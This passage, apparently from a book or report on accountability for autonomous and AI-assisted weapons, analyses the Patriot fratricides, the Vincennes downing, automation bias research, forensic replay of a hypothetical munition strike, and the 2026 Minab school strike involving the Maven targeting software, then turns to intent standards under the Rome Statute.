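The Patriot crew had few ways to discover the mistake. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew knew little about what else was in the sky. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

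If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The American investigation found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After this, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned them to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told his units to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire. The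 interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The human review failed partly because the reviewers' judgments were not independent. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that people at two batteries and the command centre all thought they were following the same missile, and that each report made the others more confident. If three people each miss one false alarm in ten, all three will miss only one in 1,000 when their mistakes are independent, but may miss as many as one in ten when they rely on the same misleading signal.

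Official bodies disagreed about whether anyone should be disciplined. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command released its findings more than 20 months after White's death and said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the crews responsible.

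The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but that in this war the system engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Counting the two aircraft, two of its 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt the next missile symbol. Many officers were also out of practice at checking one. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites a briefing in which the Army admitted that, after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

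Stricter supervision also had a drawback. After White's death, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Fortunately, Iraq had no missiles left for Patriot to intercept.

### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

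Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* had made a similar mistake, but by misreading largely correct data rather than by accepting a false classification, as the Patriot crews did. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Captain William Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

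The US government's first account was badly wrong. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that the airliner was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

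The ship's equipment had also picked up the airliner's identification signal. According to Snopes, every console showed Mode III, a code that both civilian and military aircraft use, but the crew remembered seeing Mode II, a military code. They called the aircraft seven times on emergency frequencies but never on the air traffic control frequencies, where a civilian pilot was most likely to hear them.

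Rogers had more than three times as long to decide as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and someone on his ship could have given him the correct altitude. Both facts strengthen the case for human fault. But he was also directing a gun battle and depended on what his crew told him, so it is less clear how much of the fault was his.

Nobody on the ship received a lasting formal penalty. The inquiry did not blame the captain and crew. The memorandum approving the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) instructed the regional command to withdraw the one administrative censure it mentioned. doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655* reports that some analysts have blamed Rogers for being too aggressive, while others point to wider confusion on board.

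In 1996, the United States settled a case that Iran had brought against it before the International Court of Justice. It agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died, without admitting legal liability. The families received compensation from a state almost eight years after the deaths, although no individual had accepted blame.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. It can also lead them to do nothing because the machine gives no warning, as when an operator sees the munition approach a bus and doesn't press the button.

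Psychologists also study *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the *Vincennes* as an example, stating that its Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. That claim seems too strong, because a Mode III signal can come from a civilian or military aircraft, and the crew still had to interpret the data.

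Their own experiment is the best recent evidence on automation bias in people training to be officers. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants looked at ten aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds each, and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most trials, they then received advice, some of it wrong, from what they were told was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

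Across all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets knew more about AI and had more military training, but the experiment can't show which of these, if either, made the difference.

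Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discounted good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading. It seems to count people as rejecting advice when they kept their first answer because the AI agreed with it. The calculation for the cadets uses 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier trials with AI advice of any kind (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519).

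The cadets' low error rate is encouraging, but the experiment made their task easier by having them give their own answer before they saw the advice. A Patriot crew sees the computer's classification first, and so would the munition's operator. The cadets also didn't have to stay alert through a long watch. The general who asked for Hawley's help after the 2003 shootings described a Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Nor did the cadets have to work at the pace of the war against Iran, in which the US military reportedly used its Maven system to get targeting information to commanders within minutes.

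Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the tests resemble the task, but the munition's desert tests would be a poor reason to trust it in the valley.

A more reliable weapon may also make its supervisor less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Suppose a munition picks the wrong target in 1% of attacks and the operator catches 90% of these mistakes, so 0.1% of attacks hit the wrong target. Engineers then cut the munition's error rate to 0.2%, but the operator comes to trust it and catches only 40% of its mistakes. Now 0.12% of attacks hit the wrong target, slightly more than before.

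Research outside the military gives some reason to hope that operators can avoid automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Soldiers on watch also have strong reasons to care about the result. But the Patriot crews were doing their own jobs too, and their training had taught them to trust the computer.

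### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice.

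After the attack on the bus, the army could truthfully say that an operator had a live picture and a working abort button for 20 seconds and did nothing. It might not mention that the operator was watching six munitions, that the screen showed the label "launcher", or that this label had been correct in the previous 200 attacks. Longo expects blame to fall on the nearest operator unless the organisation has made clear who is accountable for what.

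The historical cases only partly fit this prediction. The Army board's recommendation to reprimand the tactical director comes closest, because he had tried to add a safeguard and the automatic mode defeated it. But Central Command decided against discipline, and neither the Tornado crew's commanders nor the *Vincennes*'s captain received a formal penalty. In the Patriot cases, the operators were excused because they had followed the rules, and the official summaries named nobody as accountable for the rules, the training or the use of automatic mode.

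In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. The Navy removed the ship's captain the following month but declined to say what other accountability measures it had taken, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A captain has real authority over a ship, so his removal may have been fair. But TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the investigation also found that the cruiser and the rest of its group had lacked opportunities to train together, and the public can't tell whether anyone was held accountable for that lack of training.

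A fair test is whether a competent person with the same training, screen and time would probably have stopped the attack. Suppose a munition hits a bus. An operator who had only that munition to watch, a clear picture and 20 seconds to act, but was reading messages on a phone, fails the test and deserves blame. A competent person probably wouldn't have stopped the attack while watching six munitions and seeing the bus only as an icon marked "launcher". In that case, blame may belong to whoever arranged the supervision, if they knew or should have known it would fail.

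The Army had such a warning about Patriot in 1992, when Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of leaving people to monitor automated air defences and urged the system's developers and trainers to be cautious about automatic mode. His warnings had no effect, and the Army later reduced crews' training and experience. After the 2003 shootings, a senior specialist on the investigating team told him that in the paper he had predicted everything that happened.

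Supervision places responsibility on the right person when the supervisor had a real chance to prevent the harm. Otherwise, it can place responsibility on the wrong person by making the operator appear to be in control. The Patriot cases suggest that it can also hide responsibility, because investigators may clear the operators without asking who gave them a job that people were known to do badly.

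## Reconstructing a failure after the attack

After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, some of the ship's crew remembered seeing a military identification code. Investigators could correct them because the ship's equipment had recorded the signal. A munition that destroys itself leaves no such equipment behind, and if nobody was supervising it, investigators have no crew to question either. Whoever investigates the attack on the bus has to rely on data that the army arranged beforehand to receive and keep.

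The investigators first preserve that data. They can then replay the attack, change the inputs to find out which ones mattered, and work out who knew what and when. They learn about the munition from the replays, but whether anyone was at fault depends mostly on what people knew.

### Preserving the evidence

The engineers need to know what the munition's sensors detected, which version of the software was running and what settings the commander had chosen. If there was an operator, the engineers also need to know what the screen showed and which buttons the operator pressed. The software version is easy to lose. If the army updates all its munitions a week after the attack and keeps no copy of the old program, the engineers will be testing a different weapon from the one that hit the bus. The problem is worse if the munition keeps learning in use, because the only copy of its latest weights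 may have been destroyed with it.

Designers decide in advance how much sensor data will survive. Suppose the munition's sensors produce 5 megabytes a second, or 12 gigabytes in 40 minutes. A radio link that carries 50 kilobytes a second can send back only 120 megabytes in that time, or 1% of the total. If the designers use the link for rough video, the operator will have something to watch, but the engineers may be unable to tell a load of pipes from a ladder. The designers could instead send one sharp picture of each vehicle that the munition assesses as a possible target. The engineers would then see the bus clearly, but the operator would see very little before impact.

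Small timing errors can also shift blame from one person to another. Suppose the control station recorded an abort command at 14:40:12, and the munition's last transmission, sent just before impact, was stamped 14:40:14. The operator seems to have acted in time, and the munition seems to have failed to respond. But if its clock was running four seconds fast, the munition hit the bus at 14:40:10, two seconds before the abort command.

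Outsiders may suspect an army of altering records that embarrass it. To reassure them, the army can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters, on the day of the attack and deposit it with a court or a parliamentary committee. If anyone later changes the file, its fingerprint will no longer match the deposited one. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the file's contents, so the army can do this even if the target profile is secret. No treaty on autonomous weapons requires any of these steps, and the states negotiating under the CCW have deleted traceability from their draft.

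### Replaying the attack

The engineers next feed the recorded data and settings into the preserved software. Suppose the munition attacks anything with a "launcher score" above 0.80, and it gave the bus 0.93. If the replay also gives 0.93, the engineers can reproduce the mistake and look for its source in the software, the settings or the sensor data. If the replay gives 0.40, something happened that the records don't contain. Perhaps the processor overheated and corrupted the calculation, or the radio link degraded the picture that the engineers are now using. A failed replay suggests that they should examine the hardware before they blame the target profile.

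They can then change one input at a time. Suppose they suspect both the pipes on the roof and the heat sensor, which had drifted out of calibration:

| Replay | Launcher score | Does the munition attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 0.93 | Yes |
| Pipes removed from the picture | 0.85 | Yes |
| Heat reading corrected | 0.84 | Yes |
| Both changes | 0.31 | No |

Each factor alone was enough to make the munition attack the bus, so removing only one made no difference. Investigators who made one change at a time would therefore conclude that neither factor mattered. The engineers have to test combinations as well, and ten suspected factors give 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all.

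This kind of result gives everyone involved an excuse. The data team, which left loaded buses out of its pictures, can truthfully say that including them would not have saved this bus. The maintenance crew can say the same about the sensor. If investigators accepted both excuses, nobody would be responsible for an attack that two careless teams had caused. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, courts have often treated each fire as a cause. Investigators could likewise treat both the pipes and the sensor as causes.

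### Why a replay may not reveal the reason

An explanation of a machine's output is *faithful* if it describes how the machine produced that output. An explanation can predict the output accurately without being faithful. For example, someone might correctly predict that a neighbour will carry an umbrella whenever the bus is late, but the prediction works only because rain causes both.

In the replays, once the engineers have corrected the heat reading, erasing the pipes lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.31. There are at least three possible reasons for the drop. The software may have learned to treat long tubes as missiles. It may have learned to recognise buses by their roof hatches, which the pipes covered. Or it may be reacting to the smooth patch the engineers left when they erased the pipes, because nothing like it appeared in the training data.

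Further experiments can separate these explanations. The engineers could film a real bus with and without pipes, which avoids editing the picture. They could then remove the pipes and cover the hatches with a flat sheet. If the score stays high, the hatches matter. Each experiment rules out some explanations, but there may be others nobody has thought of.

Engineers can also fit a simple rule to the software's outputs, such as "attack anything longer than nine metres with tubes on top". Even if the rule matches the munition's decisions on 97 of 100 pictures, the munition may be using something else that usually goes with length and tubes. Asking a system that can produce language to explain its decision doesn't solve the problem either, because the explanation is another output and may not describe the process that led to the decision.

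Investigators can often decide who was at fault without a faithful explanation of why the munition attacked. To judge whether the test team should have included loaded buses, they only need to show that such a test would have exposed the error. The explanation matters more for repairs. If the engineers add pictures of pipes to the training data when the real problem was the hidden hatches, the munition may next attack a bus with suitcases on its roof. The explanation also matters to the families, who may want more than a list of changes that would have saved the passengers. They could at least question a soldier, although soldiers can also be wrong about their own reasons.

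### Who knew what, and when

Even if a warning existed, the commander may not have received, opened or understood it. Investigators therefore need the documents and the dates on which people wrote, sent and opened them.

Suppose an engineer reports on 3 March that the munition has trouble with long vehicles. On 10 March, the test manager marks the problem as low priority. The commander receives a 90-page summary of the tests on 2 April and releases the munition on 4 April. If the manager left the problem out of the summary, the commander's ignorance is probably blameless, and the manager has to explain the omission. If the problem is mentioned on page 71, investigators have to decide whether a reasonable commander would have read that far.

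Page 71 will look much more important to people who already know about the bus. To reduce this hindsight bias, investigators could give the same 90 pages to several commanders who haven't heard about the attack and ask whether they would release the munition. If most of them would, the commander who released it was probably no more careless than the army's other commanders. The army would then have to justify giving commanders 90 pages to read in two days.

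### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Missing evidence can stop an investigation at any of these stages. Engineers cannot run a replay without the sensor data, and they may not even be able to tell whether the weapon was acting autonomously if they lack the mission settings and the operator's inputs.

In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on the 2020 fighting in Libya, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, among the weapons the pursuing forces had used. It described these weapons as programmed to attack targets "without requiring data connectivity" between the operator and the munition.

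The panel did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its target, or establish that one had killed anybody, though many journalists took its sentence to mean that a machine had hunted people on its own for the first time. The sentence could describe how someone had set up the weapons for this battle, or only what they were capable of. STM's chief executive later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. STM has an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody has published evidence that settles the matter.

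Wreckage alone would not show whether the drone attacked autonomously. Someone who finds a rotor and part of a circuit board may be able to identify the model, but the same model can fly in more than one mode. Proof that the drone had no data link at the moment of impact would not be enough either, since an operator could have picked the target a minute earlier and then lost contact. By the ICRC's definition, a weapon that only locks on to a target a person has chosen is not autonomous.

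The mission settings and the control station's log could show which mode the operator used, but neither has become public, and they may no longer exist. The question of responsibility therefore remains open, because it depends on whether the operator or the drone chose the target. If the operator chose it, that person is responsible for the choice. If the drone chose it, investigators would have to look instead at who released it and what that person knew about its ability to tell soldiers from civilians.

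### The strike on the school in Minab

The American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, is much better documented. AI decision-support software helped to select the target, but people approved it and launched the missiles, and nobody has produced evidence that an autonomous weapon chose the school. The case shows how hard it can be to establish who knew what, even when the weapon worked exactly as its users directed.

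On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school. A fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council had set up in 2022 to investigate abuses by Iran's government also examined the strike. According to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article on the advocacy site YAC News that quotes the mission's report, the missiles arrived between 10:30 and 11:30 in the morning, during the school week. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next to it. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

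The mission described the interval between the two missiles as brief. Anadolu's Turkish-language report *CNN* (2026) says Iran's Red Crescent put it at 40 minutes. The difference matters because 40 minutes might have given someone time to notice the mistake and call off the second missile.

Reported death tolls differ. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, gives a total of 156: 120 pupils (47 girls and 73 boys), 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Shalev's newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) attributes the same total to Minab's prosecutor and adds that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The UN mission put the toll at more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission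 on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

Several earlier figures were higher. In March, Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*, from the same month, gives 168 deaths, including more than 100 children. Iranian state media also used the number 168, but news organisations have reported it differently. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* treats it as the total, while Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, gives 168 children and 14 adults. The later, itemised counts of 156 and 157 are probably more accurate.

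### How the school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the American side comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It describes an accumulation of small failures, several of them years old.

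The building had once been part of a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, a summary of CNN's reporting, describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and separate school entrance by 2016. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images found that the school appeared to be fully separated from the base by 2017. A 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

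In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and entered a note about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. The database went on listing the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for almost seven years.

As the war approached, the military had to prepare targets very quickly. It hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which also summarizes CNN's reporting. Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old.

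The listing then went into the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. Officials told Bloomberg that the site came out of Maven as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing target lists. People involved in the Pentagon's review said Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes. Analysts, lawyers and commanders traditionally review targets too, but the officials said the rush had left less time to finalise them.

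Officials told Bloomberg that no specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the school site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. These specialists had routinely reviewed targets in recent years, although the rules did not require it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their numbers across several Pentagon teams by about 90%, and the team at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, had shrunk from ten people to one.

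The cuts made a full check almost impossible at this speed. If one specialist needs 30 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. That is 50 hours each for a team of ten, or more than 12 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. But a team of ten could have started with fixed sites whose records were ten years old, and a glance at a picture of the playground might have been enough.

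### How much the software contributed

Investigators cannot replay a human process, but they can ask which changes would have made a difference. If the analyst's note had reached the database, planners would probably have removed the school from the list or looked at it again. If they had not used Maven, the database would still have described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The planners might have spent longer on the list, and someone might then have examined a recent picture, but this is less certain. Bloomberg's report does not establish whether a civilian-harm review would have caught the mistake.

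So the old record is the clearest cause, and the software probably contributed mainly by speeding up a process that depended on that record. But officials also told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. If the officials were right, this is an example of automation bias.

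CNN's account is more critical of the commanders. Its sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry alerts that some records needed checking, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway for "expediency". One source described the data as "obviously old info".

Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one program while most staff were looking at another, or if staff relied on Maven while their commanders knew not to. The difference matters for accountability because an officer who wrongly assumed that the software would raise an alarm may have been badly trained, but a commander who saw the alarm and dismissed it chose to take the risk. A log of who opened which alert would help show which happened, if the system kept one.

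Even on CNN's account, the alerts warned that certain records were old but did not identify the building as a school. The warning was general, but it had an obvious remedy in looking at a newer picture, so it was much more useful to a commander than knowing that any weapon may go wrong.

### What the parties have said about responsibility

The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that in March Donald Trump suggested Iran might have been responsible for the strike on the school because "other nations have Tomahawks". In June, he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. In July, he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike. But he also doubted that there could be a conclusive report and suggested, without offering evidence, that images of missile fragments might be "AI generated".

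Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, was more forthcoming: according to Shalev, he told Congress on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The government has still not publicly accepted responsibility. When asked, officials have said that the United States does not target civilians, which does not rule out hitting a school by mistake.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that people who use tools such as Maven often come to understand the tools differently from what the contracts set out.

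This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Maven malfunctioned. It is less convincing as a complete answer if Palantir knew that officers expected warnings the software did not provide, because it could have corrected them. Palantir employs several former senior officers, some with high-level clearances at Centcom's headquarters, so it had people in a position to notice the misunderstanding. It is not known whether any of them did.

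After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was technically possible, at least by then, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier. American courts generally refuse to treat a repair after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, partly because that would discourage repairs.

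The UN mission blamed the United States. It found that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. It does not follow that anyone intended to kill children, because whoever targeted the building could have been wrong about what it was.

The mission also concluded that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target went beyond negligence. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". On that basis, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

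Amnesty International had earlier said that if the attackers failed to recognise the school, this would point to gross negligence. It said the attack would be reckless if they knew a school stood next to the base and did not take feasible precautions, such as striking at night. The mission's finding falls between the two, since people can be reckless about whether a building is a school without knowing that it is one.

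The mission had limited evidence of what Americans knew. It interviewed 73 people for a report that also covers Iran's violent crackdown on protesters, and it used satellite images, videos, photographs, analysis of the munitions and official Iranian statements. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. A failure to update a database would ordinarily suggest negligence. The alerts CNN's sources described are stronger evidence of recklessness, because they suggest that someone knew the records were unreliable and went ahead. The mission wrote of what "the US" was aware of, but a criminal court would have to establish what a particular person knew.

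The White House dismissed the mission's parent body as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. As reported by Gulf News, neither response offered a different account of how the missiles came to hit the school. Months earlier, Human Rights Watch had reached a conclusion similar to the mission's, arguing that the reported findings could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake".

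### An investigation finished but not published

Wiener's explanation for late criticism does not fit this case, because nobody had to spend months working out what a machine had done. Officials told Bloomberg that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. According to Cohen, the military completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, and both pointed to the same conclusion.

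By early July it had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant images and intelligence. One source told Cohen that the Pentagon was "in damage control". The previous year, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job.

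A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. The Pentagon had appointed a general from outside Centcom to investigate, and the official said this inquiry replaced the third stage because it had to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike. This reasoning has some merit. Human Rights Watch, citing the New York Times, reports that the DIA supplied the outdated data, so its analysts would have been examining their own agency's mistake. But another source said the two reviews could have gone ahead together.

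The general submitted findings in April. The official said Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. Meanwhile, Centcom allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews with the people involved. This restriction is more serious than the delay in publication, because commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have learned from those interviews how the earlier mistake happened. An army can keep its findings from the public for a while and still use them to protect civilians, but only if it shares them with the people who plan attacks.

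In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. Officials had described it as all but complete for months, while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing. A House bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the final report to the armed services committee, so the Pentagon could postpone the deadline by not declaring the report complete. The Senate's draft was also meant to force the report's release.

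The Pentagon had still not published its conclusions by 27 November, after the elections, according to ABC Color. As of early December, the United States had not announced any disciplinary action or prosecution over the strike. On 24 November, a court in Tehran held the first hearing in a civil case by relatives seeking compensation from Washington. A father whose son Ali died at the school told EFE that he wanted to know how and why a country with the best missiles, radars and satellites had attacked it.

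### What nobody could have known, and what people failed to pass on

In the bus case, careful engineers might never have thought of pipes on a roof. In Minab, by contrast, very little of what mattered was unknowable:

| Information | Who had it before the strike | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The school had its own walls, entrance and playground | Anyone who looked at commercial satellite images from 2017 or 2018 | Nobody corrected the target record |
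| The site had changed | An American analyst, in 2019 | The note stayed in an unconnected system |
| Some target records were badly out of date | Senior commanders, according to CNN's sources | They approved strikes anyway |
| No civilian-harm specialist had reviewed the site | Presumably the planners who left the specialists out | The strike went ahead without a review |

People may be unable to find information that their own organisation holds. Even a careful search of the main database in February 2026 would not have found the analyst's note. An officer who searched there has an excuse for not knowing about the note, but that excuse does not cover whoever was responsible for connecting the two systems, or anyone who had heard that they were not connected.

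The analyst may have done everything the job required. Investigators would need to know whether anyone had told the analyst that notes in that system did not reach the targeting database, and whether there was another way to report that a school was on a list of military sites. If the analyst reasonably believed somebody else would see the note, the fault lies more with the people who designed and ran the arrangement than with the analyst who noticed the change.

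The commanders have a weaker excuse, if CNN's sources are right. Even without the note, an alert that a record was years old gave them a reason to order a new check. They could argue that delaying the opening attack would have let Iran strike first. That might justify hitting some targets on old information, such as a missile battery about to fire, but it is much harder to justify hitting a fixed building that way. To judge the argument, investigators would have to know what the commanders expected this building to contain and which of them had seen the alert.

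## Whether criminal law can reach the people involved

The UN mission on the Minab strike found awareness of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. That would probably not be enough to convict anyone at the International Criminal Court (ICC), where most war crimes require intent and knowledge. People who release autonomous weapons are more likely to risk civilians' lives than to intend to kill them, so the mental element is usually the hardest part of the case against them.

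### What a prosecutor must prove

Two treaties matter most. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the ICC and defines the crimes it can try. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges its member states to prosecute the most serious violations, known as grave breaches.

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to direct attacks intentionally against civilians. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, sets out what the prosecutor has to prove:

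- The accused directed an attack.
- The object of the attack was a civilian population, or individual civilians who were not taking a direct part in the fighting.
- The accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack.
- The attack took place in an armed conflict and had a connection with it.
- The accused was aware of the facts that made it an armed conflict.

In the bus case, nobody would dispute that there was an armed conflict. It is less clear that the commander directed an attack on the bus, and Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines whether such a strike counts as the user's act at all. If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, the commander did direct one, but at launchers. The prosecution would then fail because the commander never intended to make civilians the object of the attack.

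A separate crime, launching a disproportionate attack, covers people who aim at a military target and accept far too much civilian harm. The prosecutor must prove that the accused knew the attack would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage they expected. A commander who sends a munition at one launcher parked outside a crowded bus station, expecting 50 civilian deaths, might be guilty, unlike the commander in the bus case, who expected none. The Rome Statute makes this a crime only in international armed conflicts, broadly wars between states. Additional Protocol I has a similar grave breach, and *Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) notes that it also requires knowledge that the attack would be disproportionate.

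Article 30 of the Rome Statute defines intent and knowledge for most crimes tried by the International Criminal Court (ICC). A person intends *conduct* if they mean to engage in it. They intend a *consequence* if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know of a *circumstance* if they are aware that it exists. When the ICC tried Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the judges held that being aware of a future consequence means being virtually certain that it will occur. They also treated making civilians the object of an attack as conduct, which the accused must mean to engage in.

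Prosecutors can instead charge the killing itself, as "wilful killing" in an international conflict or "murder" in any other. Because death is a consequence of the accused's conduct, a prosecutor can establish intent by proving that the accused was virtually certain it would occur, even if the accused did not want it. The accused must also have known the facts that protected the victims, such as that they were civilians.

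### Why knowing the error rate may not be enough

In an earlier example, a commander released the munition knowing it had a 64% chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle. Most people would find the release outrageous, but a 64% chance is not virtual certainty, and the commander did not mean to attack a civilian vehicle.

The question is harder for someone who approves many attacks. Suppose an official knows that the munition will hit a bus in 5% of its attacks in the valley, and approves 200 attacks there. The chance that at least one bus is hit is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A prosecutor could argue that the official was virtually certain that civilians would die. The defence would reply that all officials who approve long bombing campaigns are virtually certain that some bombs will go astray, and that nobody treats all these officials as murderers. On the charge of attacking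 civilians, the defence seems to have the better argument, because the official did not mean to attack any. The outcome of the murder charge is less clear, because Article 30 does not specify whether the accused must foresee a particular death or only that some deaths will occur.

### Where courts have accepted recklessness

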